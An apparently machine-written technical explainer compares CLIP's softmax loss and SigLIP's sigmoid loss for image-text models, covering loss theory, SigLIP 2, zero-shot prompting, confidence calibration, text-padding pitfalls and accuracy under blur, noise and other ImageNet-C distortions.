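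*Better Language Models Exhibit Higher Visual Alignment* (2024) compares the softmax and sigmoid losses within ShareLock, another image-text training method. The softmax loss scored higher on ImageNet (52.1% to 49.5%) and on pet breeds (43.1% to 30.8%). The sigmoid loss scored higher on car models (6.0% to 4.4%), though both scores are very low.

These comparisons show that the choice of loss makes little difference to accuracy on clean images at the batch sizes used for large models. None of them used blurred, noisy or compressed test images, and two models with equal clean accuracy could still differ under distortion.

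### Training on damaged data

The training-noise experiment mentioned earlier comes closest to supporting a robustness claim for the sigmoid loss. Zhai and colleagues trained pairs of models, one with each loss, under five conditions. In the first three, they damaged a fraction p of only the images, only the captions or only the pairings. In the fourth, they damaged images and captions, each with probability p, and in the fifth, all three.

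The models had M/16 image encoders, a size smaller than base, and matching text encoders. Each model trained on 3.6 billion examples with a batch size of 16,384. The probability of damage, p, went up to about 0.4 for a single kind of damage and about 0.2 for the two combinations. In the last condition, which combined three kinds of damage, p = 0.2 would leave only about half of the pairs intact (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

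The sigmoid models were more accurate than the softmax models in all five conditions. Zhai and colleagues plot the accuracies without listing them, on an axis marked from 50% to 56%, so the lead is a few points at most. Some of it may be unrelated to the damage, since the sigmoid loss was also 0.6 points ahead at a batch size of 16k in the larger models trained on undamaged data. A lead that widens as p rises would be stronger evidence that the sigmoid loss handles damaged data better. Zhai and colleagues do describe the sigmoid models as "increasingly robust", but it is hard to judge how much the lead widens without the values.

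This experiment measures tolerance of bad training data. It doesn't directly measure performance on blurred or noisy test images, because the ImageNet test pictures were undamaged. The damaged training images also didn't resemble noisy photographs. A grainy picture of a dog still shows the dog, whereas these images were squares of random pixels that the model could only usefully learn to ignore.

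Tolerance of random damage doesn't extend to every kind of bad pair, either. *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (2026) used chest X-rays paired with their reports. Many patients have similar findings, so a report often fits other patients' X-rays too, yet both losses count those combinations as negatives. With batches of 1,024, the sigmoid model collapsed to nearly random performance, just as the softmax model had. The sigmoid loss can't correct a wrong target by itself, but it helped to replace the yes-or-no targets with estimates of how compatible each image and text were.

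### Which embeddings minimise the loss

Theorists have worked out which arrangements of embeddings minimize the sigmoid loss. They assume that the encoders can produce any arrangement, so training in practice may not reach these optimal ones.

Lee, Chang and Sohn (2024), in *Analysis of Using Sigmoid Loss for Contrastive Learning*, studied the case where t and b are fixed and the embeddings have at least as many dimensions as there are pairs. The arrangement with the lowest loss then lies between two extremes, depending on t. In one, every image has the same embedding as its caption, and the pairs spread out as evenly as possible. In the other, all images point in one direction and all texts in the opposite direction, so even matching pairs have a similarity of −1. A large t favours the first extreme, while a t below a certain threshold produces the second, which is useless for classification.

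The batch from before shows how much the bias matters here. With 16,384 pairs and t = 10, the cost per image is:

| Arrangement | No bias | b = −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pairs coincide, spread out evenly | 11,351 | 1.4 |
| All images opposite all texts | 10.7 | 20 |

Without a bias, the useless arrangement's loss is about a thousand times lower than the useful one's, but setting b = −10 gives the useful one the lower loss. The models that Zhai and colleagues trained without a bias evidently did not collapse, since they reached 62.0% on ImageNet, but their t was free to grow during training.

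In *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2025) let t and b vary, as they do in SigLIP, and allowed many more pairs than dimensions. Real models have about a thousand dimensions for billions of pairs. The paper proves that the loss can approach zero exactly when every positive pair in the dataset has a similarity above some threshold θ and every negative pair has one below it. Setting b = −tθ then makes the score t·(s − θ). As t grows, the scores of positive pairs rise without limit, those of negative pairs fall without limit, and the loss on every pair approaches zero. Matching embeddings therefore don't need to coincide, or even to be very similar.

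The softmax loss has a weaker condition. Bangachev and colleagues show that for its row half, each image can have a threshold of its own. CLIP's full loss includes the columns as well, so each positive pair has to score highest in both its row and its column. The following similarities meet that condition:

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 | Caption 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | **0.3** | 0.1 | 0.1 |
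| Image 2 | 0.1 | **0.6** | 0.5 |
| Image 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | **0.6** |

Images 2 and 3 might be two golden retrievers with similar captions, and image 1 an odd picture with a vague caption. At t = 100, the softmax loss is only 0.00003, but the sigmoid loss is about 7.1 even with the best b. No single threshold can separate the positive pairs from the negative pairs, because the positive pair at 0.3 lies below the negative pairs at 0.5. To reduce the sigmoid loss, training has to raise the similarity between image 1 and its own caption or lower the similarities between each retriever and the other's caption.

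This suggests one way the loss could affect robustness. Suppose a blurry training photograph has a similarity of only 0.3 to its caption, while sharp photographs reach 0.6. The softmax loss is already low if the caption scores higher than the others in the batch. The sigmoid loss may stay high until the similarity rises past the common threshold, which would push the encoder more strongly to represent blurry and sharp photographs alike. This is only a hypothesis, and Bangachev and colleagues worked with synthetic data and ordinary ImageNet photographs. Also, a zero-shot classifier picks the highest-scoring class even if its score is below the threshold, so crossing the threshold does not in itself change the prediction.

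In real models, a single threshold almost separates positive pairs from negative ones, but some pairs still overlap. Bangachev and colleagues measured similarities on ImageNet for eight released SigLIP models. Average similarity ranged from 0.095 to 0.138 for positive pairs and from −0.038 to −0.002 for negative pairs. In the base-size models, a photograph and its matching text are typically about 84 degrees apart, close to a right angle. After excluding the lowest 5% of positive pairs and the highest 5% of negative pairs, they found a gap of 0.020 to 0.028 between the two groups. This gap does not guarantee the right answer, because in a task with 1,000 classes, 5% of the wrong texts is about 50 per image.

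Such small gaps are enough because t is large. For one released ViT-B/16 model, Bangachev and colleagues give t ≈ 117.8 and b ≈ −12.9. With these values, the score is 0 at a similarity of 0.11, and raising the similarity by 0.02 raises the score by 2.4.

They also found that a flat boundary perfectly separated the image embeddings from the text embeddings in all eight models. Researchers call this separation the modality gap, and CLIP has it too. Bangachev and colleagues proved that nearly complete separation is unavoidable with either loss when there are more pairs than dimensions, every positive pair has a similarity above 0, and every negative pair has one below 0. The low similarities of matching pairs therefore don't indicate poor training.

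### What SigLIP 2 added

Google DeepMind released a second generation of models in February 2025. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) kept the sigmoid loss and most of the architecture but added several other kinds of training.

The first addition is a decoder, a network that generates text from the image encoder's output for each patch. It learns to caption the whole image, to give the coordinates of a region that a phrase describes, and to describe a region from its coordinates. From the start of training, its loss has the same weight as the sigmoid loss. The released models don't include the decoder, but the image encoder keeps what it learned from these tasks.

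For the last 20% of training, they added two losses that involve only images. In self-distillation, the encoder being trained, called the student, receives eight partial views of an image and learns to match the output that a second encoder, the teacher, computes from the full view. The teacher is a running average of earlier versions of the student. The other loss is the masked prediction described earlier, with the teacher as the second network. Both losses use additional, altered views of the training images. The sigmoid loss still uses the originals, so that the alterations don't weaken the link between images and texts.

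Self-distillation matters for robustness because it directly trains the encoder to give similar outputs for different views of the same image. Neither CLIP's loss nor the original SigLIP's does that. If a SigLIP 2 model is robust to distortion, self-distillation may be the reason, rather than the sigmoid loss.

SigLIP 2 also trained on different data, filtered to reduce social biases, with 90% of the pairs from English web pages and 10% from pages in other languages. The smallest models, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, then trained on 4 billion more examples, with a larger model helping to choose the most useful pairs for each batch.

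| Image encoder and input size | SigLIP, ImageNet | SigLIP 2, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, 224 pixels | 76.2% | 78.2% |
| ViT-L/16, 256 pixels | 80.5% | 82.5% |
| So400m/14, 224 pixels | 82.2% | 83.2% |

Both columns come from models trained with the sigmoid loss, so these gains of one to two points must come from the other changes. Comparing CLIP with SigLIP 2 on distorted images is therefore a poor test of the loss, because those changes could also affect the results. Tschannen and colleagues left self-distillation and masked prediction out of the training of SigLIP 2's NaFlex models, which accept images of different shapes and resolutions. If a NaFlex model and a standard SigLIP 2 model respond differently to low-resolution images, the cause could be either how they handle image size or this difference in training.

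## How prompts become a classifier, and how each model reports confidence

After training, each model has two encoders and a fixed scale t, and SigLIP also has a fixed bias b. To classify photographs, a user only has to supply a list of class names. The encoders determine which class scores highest, while t and b affect only the reported confidence.

### From class names to an answer

1. Put each class name into one or more templates. The template "A photo of a {label}." turns "dog" into "A photo of a dog."
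2. Run each of these prompts through the text encoder to get an embedding of length 1.
3. If a class has several prompts, average their embeddings and scale the average back to length 1. This is a prompt ensemble.
4. Run the photograph through the image encoder.
5. Take the dot product of the image embedding with each class embedding, which gives one cosine similarity per class.
6. Choose the class with the highest similarity.

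The first three steps run once for a given list of classes, so an ensemble of 80 prompts takes no more compute per photograph than a single prompt.

Templates help because a bare class name can be ambiguous. ImageNet includes both construction cranes and the birds, and "boxer" could mean a dog or an athlete. Web captions are also rarely single words. In OpenAI's tests of CLIP on ImageNet, the template "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over bare names. Averaging over 80 templates, including "A photo of a big {label}" and "A photo of a small {label}", added another 3.5 points. The researchers also adapted prompts to the task, for example by adding "a type of pet" for pet breeds or writing "a satellite photo of" for satellite images. Hugging Face suggests "This is a photo of {label}." in its SigLIP documentation.

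The arithmetic of an ensemble is simple. If a class has K prompts with embeddings u₁ to u_K and their average is ū, then for an image embedding x:

x · ū = (x · u₁ + … + x · u_K) / K

The ensemble's similarity is this average divided by the length of ū. That length is close to 1 if the prompts have similar embeddings and smaller if they don't. Two embeddings at right angles, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), average to (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 0.71. Without the rescaling in step 3, a class would be at a disadvantage just because its prompts had dissimilar embeddings.

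### Why the scale and bias cannot change the answer

Suppose class A has a higher cosine similarity than class B, so s_A > s_B. Because t is positive, multiplying both sides by it and adding the same b preserves the inequality:

t·s_A + b > t·s_B + b

Sigmoid and softmax rank the classes in the same order. The sigmoid function rises with the score, so a class with a higher score gets a higher probability. Softmax takes the exponential of each score, which also rises with the score, and divides it by a total that is the same for every class, so it preserves the order too.

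Setting a trained model's t to 1 and its b to 0 would not change its top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is correct, on either sharp or blurred photographs. The choice of loss can therefore affect top-1 accuracy under distortion only through the embeddings that training produced.

The proof assumes that the ensemble averages embeddings. If the ensemble averages probabilities instead, t and b can change which class scores highest. Suppose an image has similarities of 0.20 and 0.05 to the two prompts for one class, and 0.14 to both prompts for another. At t = 100, the average sigmoid probability is higher for the second class if b = −12 (0.88 against 0.50) but higher for the first if b = −16 (0.49 against 0.12).

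### When a distortion changes the answer

Let x be the embedding of the clean image, r the embedding of the right class text and w that of a wrong one. The margin between them is

m = x · r − x · w

Distortion changes the image embedding from x to x + d. The wrong text now wins if

(x + d) · w > (x + d) · r

Moving the terms with d to one side and the rest to the other gives the flip condition:

d · (w − r) > m

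Only movement along the direction from the right text to the wrong one changes the margin. The earlier example had an image at (0.8, 0.6), a dog text at (0.6, 0.8) and a truck text at (−0.6, 0.8). The margin is 0.96, and w − r is (−1.2, 0), so only movement in the first coordinate affects it. If distortion moves the image to (0.6, −0.8), its embedding turns by a right angle and its similarity to the dog text drops from 0.96 to −0.28. But d · (w − r) is only 0.24, which is less than the margin, so the answer is still "dog".

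A second image, at (0.1, 0.995), is also closer to the dog text, but with a margin of 0.12. Moving it to (−0.1, 0.995) turns it by only about 11 degrees. d · (w − r) is again 0.24, but this time it exceeds the margin, so the answer changes to "truck".

The condition also gives a minimum size for the move. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so a flip requires the length of d to be greater than m divided by the length of w − r. For the same reason, the margin can't exceed the length of w − r. If the class texts for two dog breeds have a cosine similarity of 0.95, that length is √(2 − 2 × 0.95), or 0.32, so the margin between them is at most 0.32 even for a perfect photograph.

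With more than two classes, each wrong class has its own flip condition, and the prediction becomes wrong as soon as one of them is met. The new top class need not be the runner-up on the clean image, because the distortion may move the image embedding more strongly toward a class that ranked lower.

The margin can also be negative before any distortion. Bangachev and colleagues found an ImageNet photograph labelled "American chameleon" that a SigLIP model placed closer to the text "African chameleon". A distortion could correct such an error by chance. Changing the prompts changes r and w, so it can change the answer on a distorted image even if the image encoder stays the same.

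### Two ways to report confidence

Confidence can come from a softmax, the usual choice for CLIP, or from a sigmoid, which matches SigLIP's training. Softmax probabilities add up to 1 over the listed classes, but sigmoid probabilities don't have to.

Take two classes, with t = 100 and b = −12. Suppose a distortion lowers both similarities by 0.05:

| | Clean image | Distorted image |
|---|---|---|
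| Similarity to the right class | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Similarity to the wrong class | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Sigmoid probability of the right class | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Sigmoid probability of the wrong class | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| Softmax probability of the right class | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The predicted class is correct both times. The sigmoid probability drops sharply because the score of the correct class falls from 2 to −3. The softmax probability doesn't change, since it depends only on the gap between the classes, which is still 0.04, and b cancels out.

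These values of t and b are realistic. Bangachev and colleagues give t ≈ 117.8 and b ≈ −12.9 for a released ViT-B/16 model. With those values, the right class would have a sigmoid probability of 0.97 on the clean image and 0.09 on the distorted one, and a softmax probability of 0.99 on both. CLIP has no b, and its large released models have t = 100, so the softmax row applies to them unchanged. The SigLIP bias of −10 in Hugging Face's configuration file for a base-size model is the value at the start of training, not the learned value.

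With the learned values, even correct answers on clean photographs can get low sigmoid probabilities. In the checkpoint used by Bangachev and colleagues, matching ImageNet pairs have an average similarity of 0.097, which corresponds to a probability of 18% if the checkpoint is the original SigLIP base model with 384-pixel inputs. They call it SigLIP 2 but cite the original SigLIP release. In an example from Hugging Face's documentation, the label "2 cats" gets a probability of 19.8% for a photograph of two cats.

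Sigmoid probabilities have confused some users. In *Very flat output?* on a Hugging Face forum, the user Moghrua reported probabilities "almost perfectly zero" from the sample code. Another user's picture got probabilities of 0.000044 for "a cat" and 0.000001 for "a dog". In a reply, softmax gave "a cat" 0.98. For very negative scores, the sigmoid is almost the same as the exponential function, so dividing 0.000044 by the sum of the two sigmoid probabilities also gives 0.98.

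SigLIP's training helps explain the low probabilities. Matching pairs were very rare in training, but someone choosing among four labels usually expects one of them to fit. A participant in the forum discussion, apparently one of SigLIP's developers, called the released model uncalibrated and recommended adjusting b on data typical of the task.

An adjustment that suits distorted images may not suit clean ones, though. In the two-class example, raising b from −12 to −8 increases the right class's probability on the distorted image from 0.05 to 0.73, but it also increases the wrong class's probability on the clean image from 0.12 to 0.88.

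Softmax has problems too. If the similarities of two labels differ by 0.04, it gives the higher one a probability of 0.98, even if neither label is related to the image. The probability also depends on the number of labels. If the distorted image in the example had 999 wrong classes instead of one, all with a similarity of 0.05, the softmax probability of the right class would drop from 0.98 to 0.05.

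Researchers often apply softmax to SigLIP anyway. *BiCLIP* (Mantini and Shah, 2026), which presents a method for adapting these models to specialised images, describes softmax as the typical choice for zero-shot classification with SigLIP. The sample code on Hugging Face's *ViT B 16 SigLIP* page uses the sigmoid. Two papers could therefore report very different confidence for the same SigLIP model on the same blurred photographs, even with identical predictions. A comparison of calibration, meaning how closely confidence matches accuracy, has to specify whether it uses softmax or the sigmoid.

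### Does SigLIP give flatter scores?

Tang and Jacob (2025) claim in *Language as a Label* that SigLIP's scores vary less across classes than CLIP's and are more sensitive to prompt wording. They attribute both differences to the loss. They argue that softmax training scores candidate texts relative to one another, which produces larger gaps between the best and second-best class, while the sigmoid loss treats each image-text pair separately.

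They tested this on 285 photographs of people sitting, standing, or walking or running. The first set of prompts simply named the posture. The second added a short description of the action, such as "a person seated on a chair", and the third described the position of the body, such as "hips and knees bent at right angles". These are the accuracies with all three classes:

| Prompts | OpenCLIP | MetaCLIP 2 | SigLIP |
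|---|---|---|---|
| Posture name | 71.2% | 68.8% | 36.5% |
| Action description | 52.6% | 55.1% | 31.6% |
| Body position | 62.8% | 56.5% | 31.2% |

Changing the prompts moved accuracy by up to 18.6 points for the model that Tang and Jacob call OpenCLIP (actually OpenAI's ViT-B/32), 13.7 for MetaCLIP 2, a later CLIP-type model, and 5.3 for SigLIP. SigLIP was so close to chance that it had little accuracy to lose, so its smaller change isn't good evidence that it is less sensitive to wording, even though the result appears to contradict the claim that it is more sensitive. With 285 images in three classes of similar size, guessing would score between about 28% and 39% in 95% of tests, and all three SigLIP results fall in that range.

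Tang and Jacob also state that SigLIP has smaller gaps between its top two classes and worse calibration, but they give no figures for either, so it is hard to judge whether its scores are flatter. The result would depend on whether they compared cosine similarities, sigmoid probabilities or softmax probabilities.

CLIP models can be sensitive to wording too, so this sensitivity is not unique to the sigmoid loss. In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) used 190 text queries to search about a million video frames with seven CLIP-type models. Replacing words with synonyms or paraphrasing a query changed much of the ranking, and changing punctuation had a smaller effect. They did not test SigLIP, so the experiment can't show which family is more sensitive.

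### A near-chance result on altered captions

A larger experiment seems to show a more serious weakness in SigLIP. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (Lee, 2025) used 40,000 photographs from COCO, a collection with five human-written captions per image. Lee altered captions by replacing one word for an object, colour or number, so that "a cat sitting on top of a bike" might become "a person sitting on top of a bike". A model passed a comparison if it gave the true caption a higher similarity to the image than the altered one, and random guessing would pass half the time. Lee also paraphrased the captions and measured how much their similarity to the image changed.

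| Model | True caption scored higher | Average change after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 86.6% | 0.008 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 90.8% | 0.010 |
| SigLIP base, 224 pixels | 47.4% | 0.055 |
| SigLIP large, 384 pixels | 53.8% | 0.013 |
| SigLIP 2 base, 224 pixels | 64.9% | 0.041 |

Lee's explanation is that the softmax loss teaches a model to rank captions against each other, as the test requires, while the sigmoid loss scores each pair independently. But a model can still learn to rank when pairs are scored independently. Bangachev and colleagues prove that if the sigmoid loss reaches zero, every image's closest caption is its own. Real models don't reach zero loss, but they can still rank captions well. Zhai and colleagues found that the base SigLIP model with 224-pixel inputs put a correct COCO caption first for 64.4% of images, compared with 52.4% for the CLIP model of the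 same size.

That retrieval test is easier in one respect, because the competing captions describe other photographs and usually differ by more than one word. Even so, a model that can find the right caption in a large collection should be able to tell a cat from a person. When Lee changed the object in the caption, SigLIP base scored the true caption higher only 46.6% of the time, against 95.5% for CLIP. A model that gets 76.2% on ImageNet's 1,000 categories should be able to distinguish the objects used, which were everyday ones such as dogs, cats, cars and buses.

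For the edits that Lee rated strongest, SigLIP 2 preferred the true caption only 12% of the time. Judging pairs independently might explain a weak preference for the true caption, but not a strong preference for the wrong one. In Lee's examples, SigLIP also gives true captions negative similarities, such as −0.079 for the cat on the bike. Bangachev and colleagues found average similarities of 0.095 for matching ImageNet pairs and −0.031 for mismatched ones in the base 224-pixel model. The comparison is rough, because Lee chose these examples for SigLIP's failures and COCO captions are longer than ImageNet labels. Still, it suggests that something may have gone wrong with the text embeddings.

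One possible cause is missing padding, the filler tokens added to the end of a short text until it reaches a fixed length. Hugging Face's *SigLIP (base-sized model)* page gives this length as 64 tokens for one of the models Lee tested. According to the library's documentation, users should request padding to the maximum length "because that is how the model was trained".

Padding matters because SigLIP's text encoder takes the text embedding from the last position in the sequence, according to the Hugging Face configuration file. For a 12-token caption, that is position 64 if the text is padded to 64 tokens and position 12 if it isn't padded. The encoder was trained to produce its output at position 64, after processing the padding. Some software pads texts only to the length of the longest one in the batch, so a caption's embedding depends on which other captions are processed with it.

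CLIP doesn't have this problem. It takes its text embedding from the end-of-text marker, wherever that falls, and each position receives information only from earlier ones, so filler after the marker has no effect. Code that works for CLIP can therefore produce poor SigLIP embeddings without an error message, and some published SigLIP sample code leaves out the padding. The correct padded length also varies between SigLIP models. Hugging Face's configuration for a So400m model with 224-pixel inputs sets it to 16 tokens instead of 64.

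Lee says he used each model's official preprocessing but doesn't mention padding, so it isn't clear whether he padded the captions. Missing padding would fit the large changes in similarity after paraphrasing, because adding "a photo of" to a caption lengthens it and moves the last position. It would fit the large SigLIP model's results less well, because that model's similarities changed almost as little as CLIP's after paraphrasing, yet it was still close to chance on altered captions.

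A processing error seems more likely than Lee's explanation, mainly because SigLIP retrieves captions from the same collection so well. Repeating his test with the text padded to 64 tokens would be an easy way to check.

Missing padding could also have lowered SigLIP's zero-shot scores in Tang and Jacob's study, but it can't explain all of their results. In a separate experiment, they trained small classifiers on the models' image embeddings, which text padding shouldn't affect. SigLIP scored only 40.7% on the three postures, while OpenCLIP scored 67.0%. DINOv3, a model trained on images alone, also scored 40.7%, so the sigmoid loss can't be the only reason for such a low score.

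## How far accuracy falls, and whether better prompts help

Severe distortion can cut a CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet photographs by about two thirds. In *Uniformity First*, Adachi, Yamaguchi and Hamagami (2025) tested an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B, using the single prompt "a photo of a [class name]". Its accuracy fell from 67.0% on clean images to an average of 23.1% on ImageNet-C, which distorts the same photographs, at severity 5, the strongest level. Its retained accuracy was therefore 34%.

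### Which distortions cost the most

That average covers accuracies from 6% for Gaussian noise to 55% for brightness. The table compares these results with those in *BATCLIP* (Maharana, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which tested another ViT-B/16 CLIP model on ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C. CIFAR-10-C applies the same 15 types of distortion to 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. All the distorted images are at severity 5.

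| Group | Distortion | OpenCLIP, ImageNet-C | Second CLIP model, ImageNet-C | Second CLIP model, CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian | 6.0% | 11.2% | 37.9% |
| | Shot | 7.9% | 12.5% | 41.7% |
| | Impulse | 6.1% | 12.0% | 54.4% |
| Blur | Defocus | 28.2% | 23.4% | 71.8% |
| | Frosted glass | 11.8% | 15.2% | 40.9% |
| | Motion | 19.1% | 24.5% | 67.9% |
| | Zoom | 17.7% | 22.6% | 73.6% |
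| Weather | Snow | 27.8% | 32.3% | 73.9% |
| | Frost | 27.3% | 29.9% | 77.4% |
| | Fog | 34.4% | 35.9% | 70.2% |
| | Brightness | 54.8% | 54.2% | 84.5% |
| Digital | Contrast | 17.9% | 17.2% | 62.4% |
| | Elastic stretching | 13.4% | 12.7% | 53.8% |
| | Pixelation | 36.9% | 31.0% | 47.7% |
| | JPEG compression | 36.8% | 33.3% | 59.4% |
| | **Average** | 23.1% | 24.5% | 61.2% |
| | **Clean images** | 67.0% | 67.7% | 90.1% |

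Noise lowers accuracy the most on ImageNet-C. But 6% accuracy is still about 60 times what guessing among 1,000 classes would achieve, so the embeddings of very noisy photographs still contain some information about the object. Brightening lowers accuracy the least, probably because it leaves most edges and textures in place. Elastic stretching lowers accuracy almost as much as noise, although it mainly moves parts of the picture around, so loss of fine detail can't fully explain CLIP's errors.

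OpenCLIP and the second model are within a point of each other on clean images. The second model is about five points better on noise, while OpenCLIP is about five points better on defocus blur and six on pixelation. Maharana and colleagues used 5,000 images per distortion, so chance should account for only about one point. Both models have the same architecture and use the softmax loss, so neither the architecture nor the loss explains these gaps. The second model probably has OpenAI's original weights, which would mean it was trained on different data.

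A larger model does better. The ViT-L/14 that Maharana and colleagues tested averaged 39.6% on ImageNet-C at severity 5, compared with 24.5% for ViT-B/16.

### How accuracy falls with severity

Accuracy declines at every step from clean images to severity 5. These are the OpenCLIP model's averages over all 15 types, as reported by Adachi and colleagues:

| Severity | Accuracy | Loss from the previous level | Retained accuracy |
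|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 67.0% | – | 100% |
| 1 | 56.1% | 10.9 points | 84% |
| 2 | 48.5% | 7.6 points | 72% |
| 3 | 42.1% | 6.4 points | 63% |
| 4 | 32.9% | 9.3 points | 49% |
| 5 | 23.1% | 9.8 points | 34% |

The largest single drop in accuracy comes between undistorted images and the mildest level of distortion. Maharana and colleagues likewise found that severity 1 noticeably lowered accuracy for most types of distortion.

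Some papers report ImageNet-C accuracy at severity 5 only, and others average over all five levels. For this model, the five-level average is 40.5%, 17 points higher than the severity 5 figure. Two papers could therefore report very different accuracies for the same model only because they used different severity levels.

Distortion also tends to reduce accuracy more when there are more classes. Maharana and colleagues also tested on CIFAR-100-C, which has the same distortions and tiny image size as CIFAR-10-C but 100 classes instead of ten. At severity 5, their ViT-B/16 retained 68% of its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C (falling from 90.1% to 61.2%) and 54% on CIFAR-100-C (from 66.6% to 35.8%). On ImageNet-C, with 1,000 classes, it retained 36%. With more classes, there are more wrong answers a distorted image can be mistaken for, and some of them are likely to be close to the right one. The two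 CIFAR sets give a better test of the effect of class count, because ImageNet photographs also differ from CIFAR's in size and content.

Accuracy doesn't fall at the same rate for every distortion. Chandhok and Tandon (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Foundational models show Robust Visual Perception?*, tested four distortions on PASCAL VOC, a collection of ordinary-sized photographs in 20 classes. Their CLIP model, a base-size vision transformer, had these accuracies:

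| Distortion | Clean | Severity 2 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 94.2% | 81.0% | 72.6% |
| Motion blur | 94.2% | 88.3% | 57.7% |
| Fog | 94.2% | 92.7% | 82.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 94.2% | 87.6% | 36.3% |

Snow lowers accuracy by 13 points at severity 2 and 22 points at severity 5, while Gaussian noise lowers it by only 7 points at severity 2 but 58 at severity 5. A test at a single severity can therefore give a misleading ranking of distortions, and the same severity level doesn't mean the same difficulty for each distortion.

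The same study's results on CIFAR-10 are much lower than those of Maharana and colleagues. At severity 5, its CLIP model scored 14.2% with Gaussian noise and 19.2% with motion blur, while the model Maharana and colleagues tested scored 37.9% and 67.9%. Chandhok and Tandon appear to have made their own distorted CIFAR-10 images instead of using the ready-made CIFAR-10-C. If they used settings meant for larger photographs, that could explain the gap, because a blur that softens a large picture can make one that is 32 pixels wide unrecognizable.

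### Why a picture can look worse and be easier

How damaged an image looks to a person is also a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. The clearest evidence comes from chat models, which write answers to questions about images. *VLM-RobustBench* tested nine of them on 869 multiple-choice questions, with images distorted at low, middle and high severity. Strong darkening lowered average accuracy by 1.6 points, while mild frosted-glass blur, which changes a picture's appearance much less, lowered it by 8.1 points.

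Depending on the model, 64% to 90% of the 42 distortion types lowered accuracy by at most one point at low severity. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling and geometric changes, such as enlarging the image or stretching it elastically.

These figures don't apply directly to zero-shot classifiers. A chat model can sometimes answer correctly from the question alone. One of the nine, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered 90.2% of the questions correctly with the images and 42.0% without them. The chat models also often performed well under severe noise, which is the hardest distortion for the two CLIP models in the first table. The benchmark uses its own severity levels, so its "high" may not match severity 5 in ImageNet-C.

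But the OpenCLIP results contain a similar mismatch. Brightness at severity 5 lowers that model's accuracy by 12.2 points, hardly more than the average drop of 10.9 points across distortions at severity 1. Frosted-glass blur at severity 5 lowers it by 55.2 points.

### Is CLIP worse than an ordinary classifier?

An early comparison suggested that CLIP was less robust to distortion than ImageNet classifiers trained on labelled images. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP models with supervised models that had the same type of image encoder, either a ResNet or a vision transformer, on seven natural distribution shifts, three synthetic ones and 11 adversarial attacks. The synthetic shifts were ImageNet-C, a related set of gradually changing images, and a set in which artistic styles replace the original textures.

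CLIP did well on many of the natural shifts. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, the ViT-B/16 CLIP model scored 77.8%, compared with 50.9% for its supervised counterpart. Wang and colleagues suspected that overlap between CLIP's training data and the test sets explained part of this advantage. On the synthetic shifts and adversarial attacks, CLIP's robustness was on average 11.8% lower than the supervised models'. That average combines attacks and distortions, so it doesn't measure the effect of blur or noise alone.

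Much of CLIP's deficit on distorted images was probably already present on clean ones. The supervised ViT-B/16 scored 84.2% on clean ImageNet, and the CLIP version scored 66.9%. Wang and colleagues calculated effective robustness, which accounts for clean accuracy, and found the two kinds of model comparable. CLIP classified about as many distorted images correctly as its clean accuracy would predict.

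Later work has shown that the comparison depends on what changes in the image. In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 models trained without captions. They used ImageNet-X, which labels how each ImageNet photograph is unusual, for example in pose, colour or texture. For each factor, they fitted a line relating accuracy on the affected photographs to overall accuracy. CLIP models were above the other models' line on six of the ten factors, including colour, shape, texture and object size, but below it for unusual poses and objects only partly in view.

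These photographs were unaltered, so the results don't contradict the earlier finding about synthetic shifts. But they do show that it would be misleading to call CLIP more or less robust than supervised models overall.

Tu and colleagues also measured calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Without adjustment, CLIP was not consistently better calibrated than the supervised models. After they chose a new temperature for each model using half of ImageNet's clean validation images, the zero-shot CLIP models were better calibrated than the others, even on natural shifts. They did not test whether this adjustment also works on blurred or noisy photographs.

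### Does a better prompt help?

Users can change the prompts without retraining the model, so better wording would be the easiest remedy for distortion. Adachi and colleagues tried two alternatives to the single prompt. The first was the standard ensemble of 80 templates, which includes "a bad photo of a [class name]".

The second approach was to name the distortion in the prompt, as in "a photo of a [class name] corrupted by [corruption name]". The language model GPT-4o wrote ten synonyms for each distortion's name, and the resulting prompts were combined. The prompts always named the correct distortion, information that would rarely be available in practice.

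| Test images | One prompt | 80 prompts | Distortion named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 67.0% | 67.6% | – |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 74.4% | 76.5% | – |
| Gaussian noise | 6.0% | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Defocus blur | 28.2% | 29.1% | 26.5% |
| Motion blur | 19.1% | 20.6% | 18.4% |
| Fog | 34.4% | 36.0% | 33.4% |
| All 15 distortions | 23.1% | 24.0% | 22.7% |

The ensemble recovered 0.9 points of a 44-point loss. Naming the distortion in the prompt slightly lowered average accuracy. The ensemble's largest gain in the table is on ImageNet-R, where the prompt causes some of the errors because "a photo of a dog" is a poor description of a drawing of a dog. The original prompt was already accurate for noisy photographs, since they are still photographs.

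The arithmetic of the classifier helps explain why naming the distortion does so little. Suppose the extra words add the same vector v to the embedding of every class text. If r is the text for the right class, w is the text for a wrong one and x is the image embedding, the new margin is

x · (r + v) − x · (w + v) = x · r − x · w

The extra words raise or lower every class's similarity by roughly the same amount, so the ranking mostly stays the same. The shifts aren't exactly equal, because the same words can affect classes differently and because each embedding is scaled back to length 1. These differences can change some answers, but there is no reason for the changes to favour the right class.

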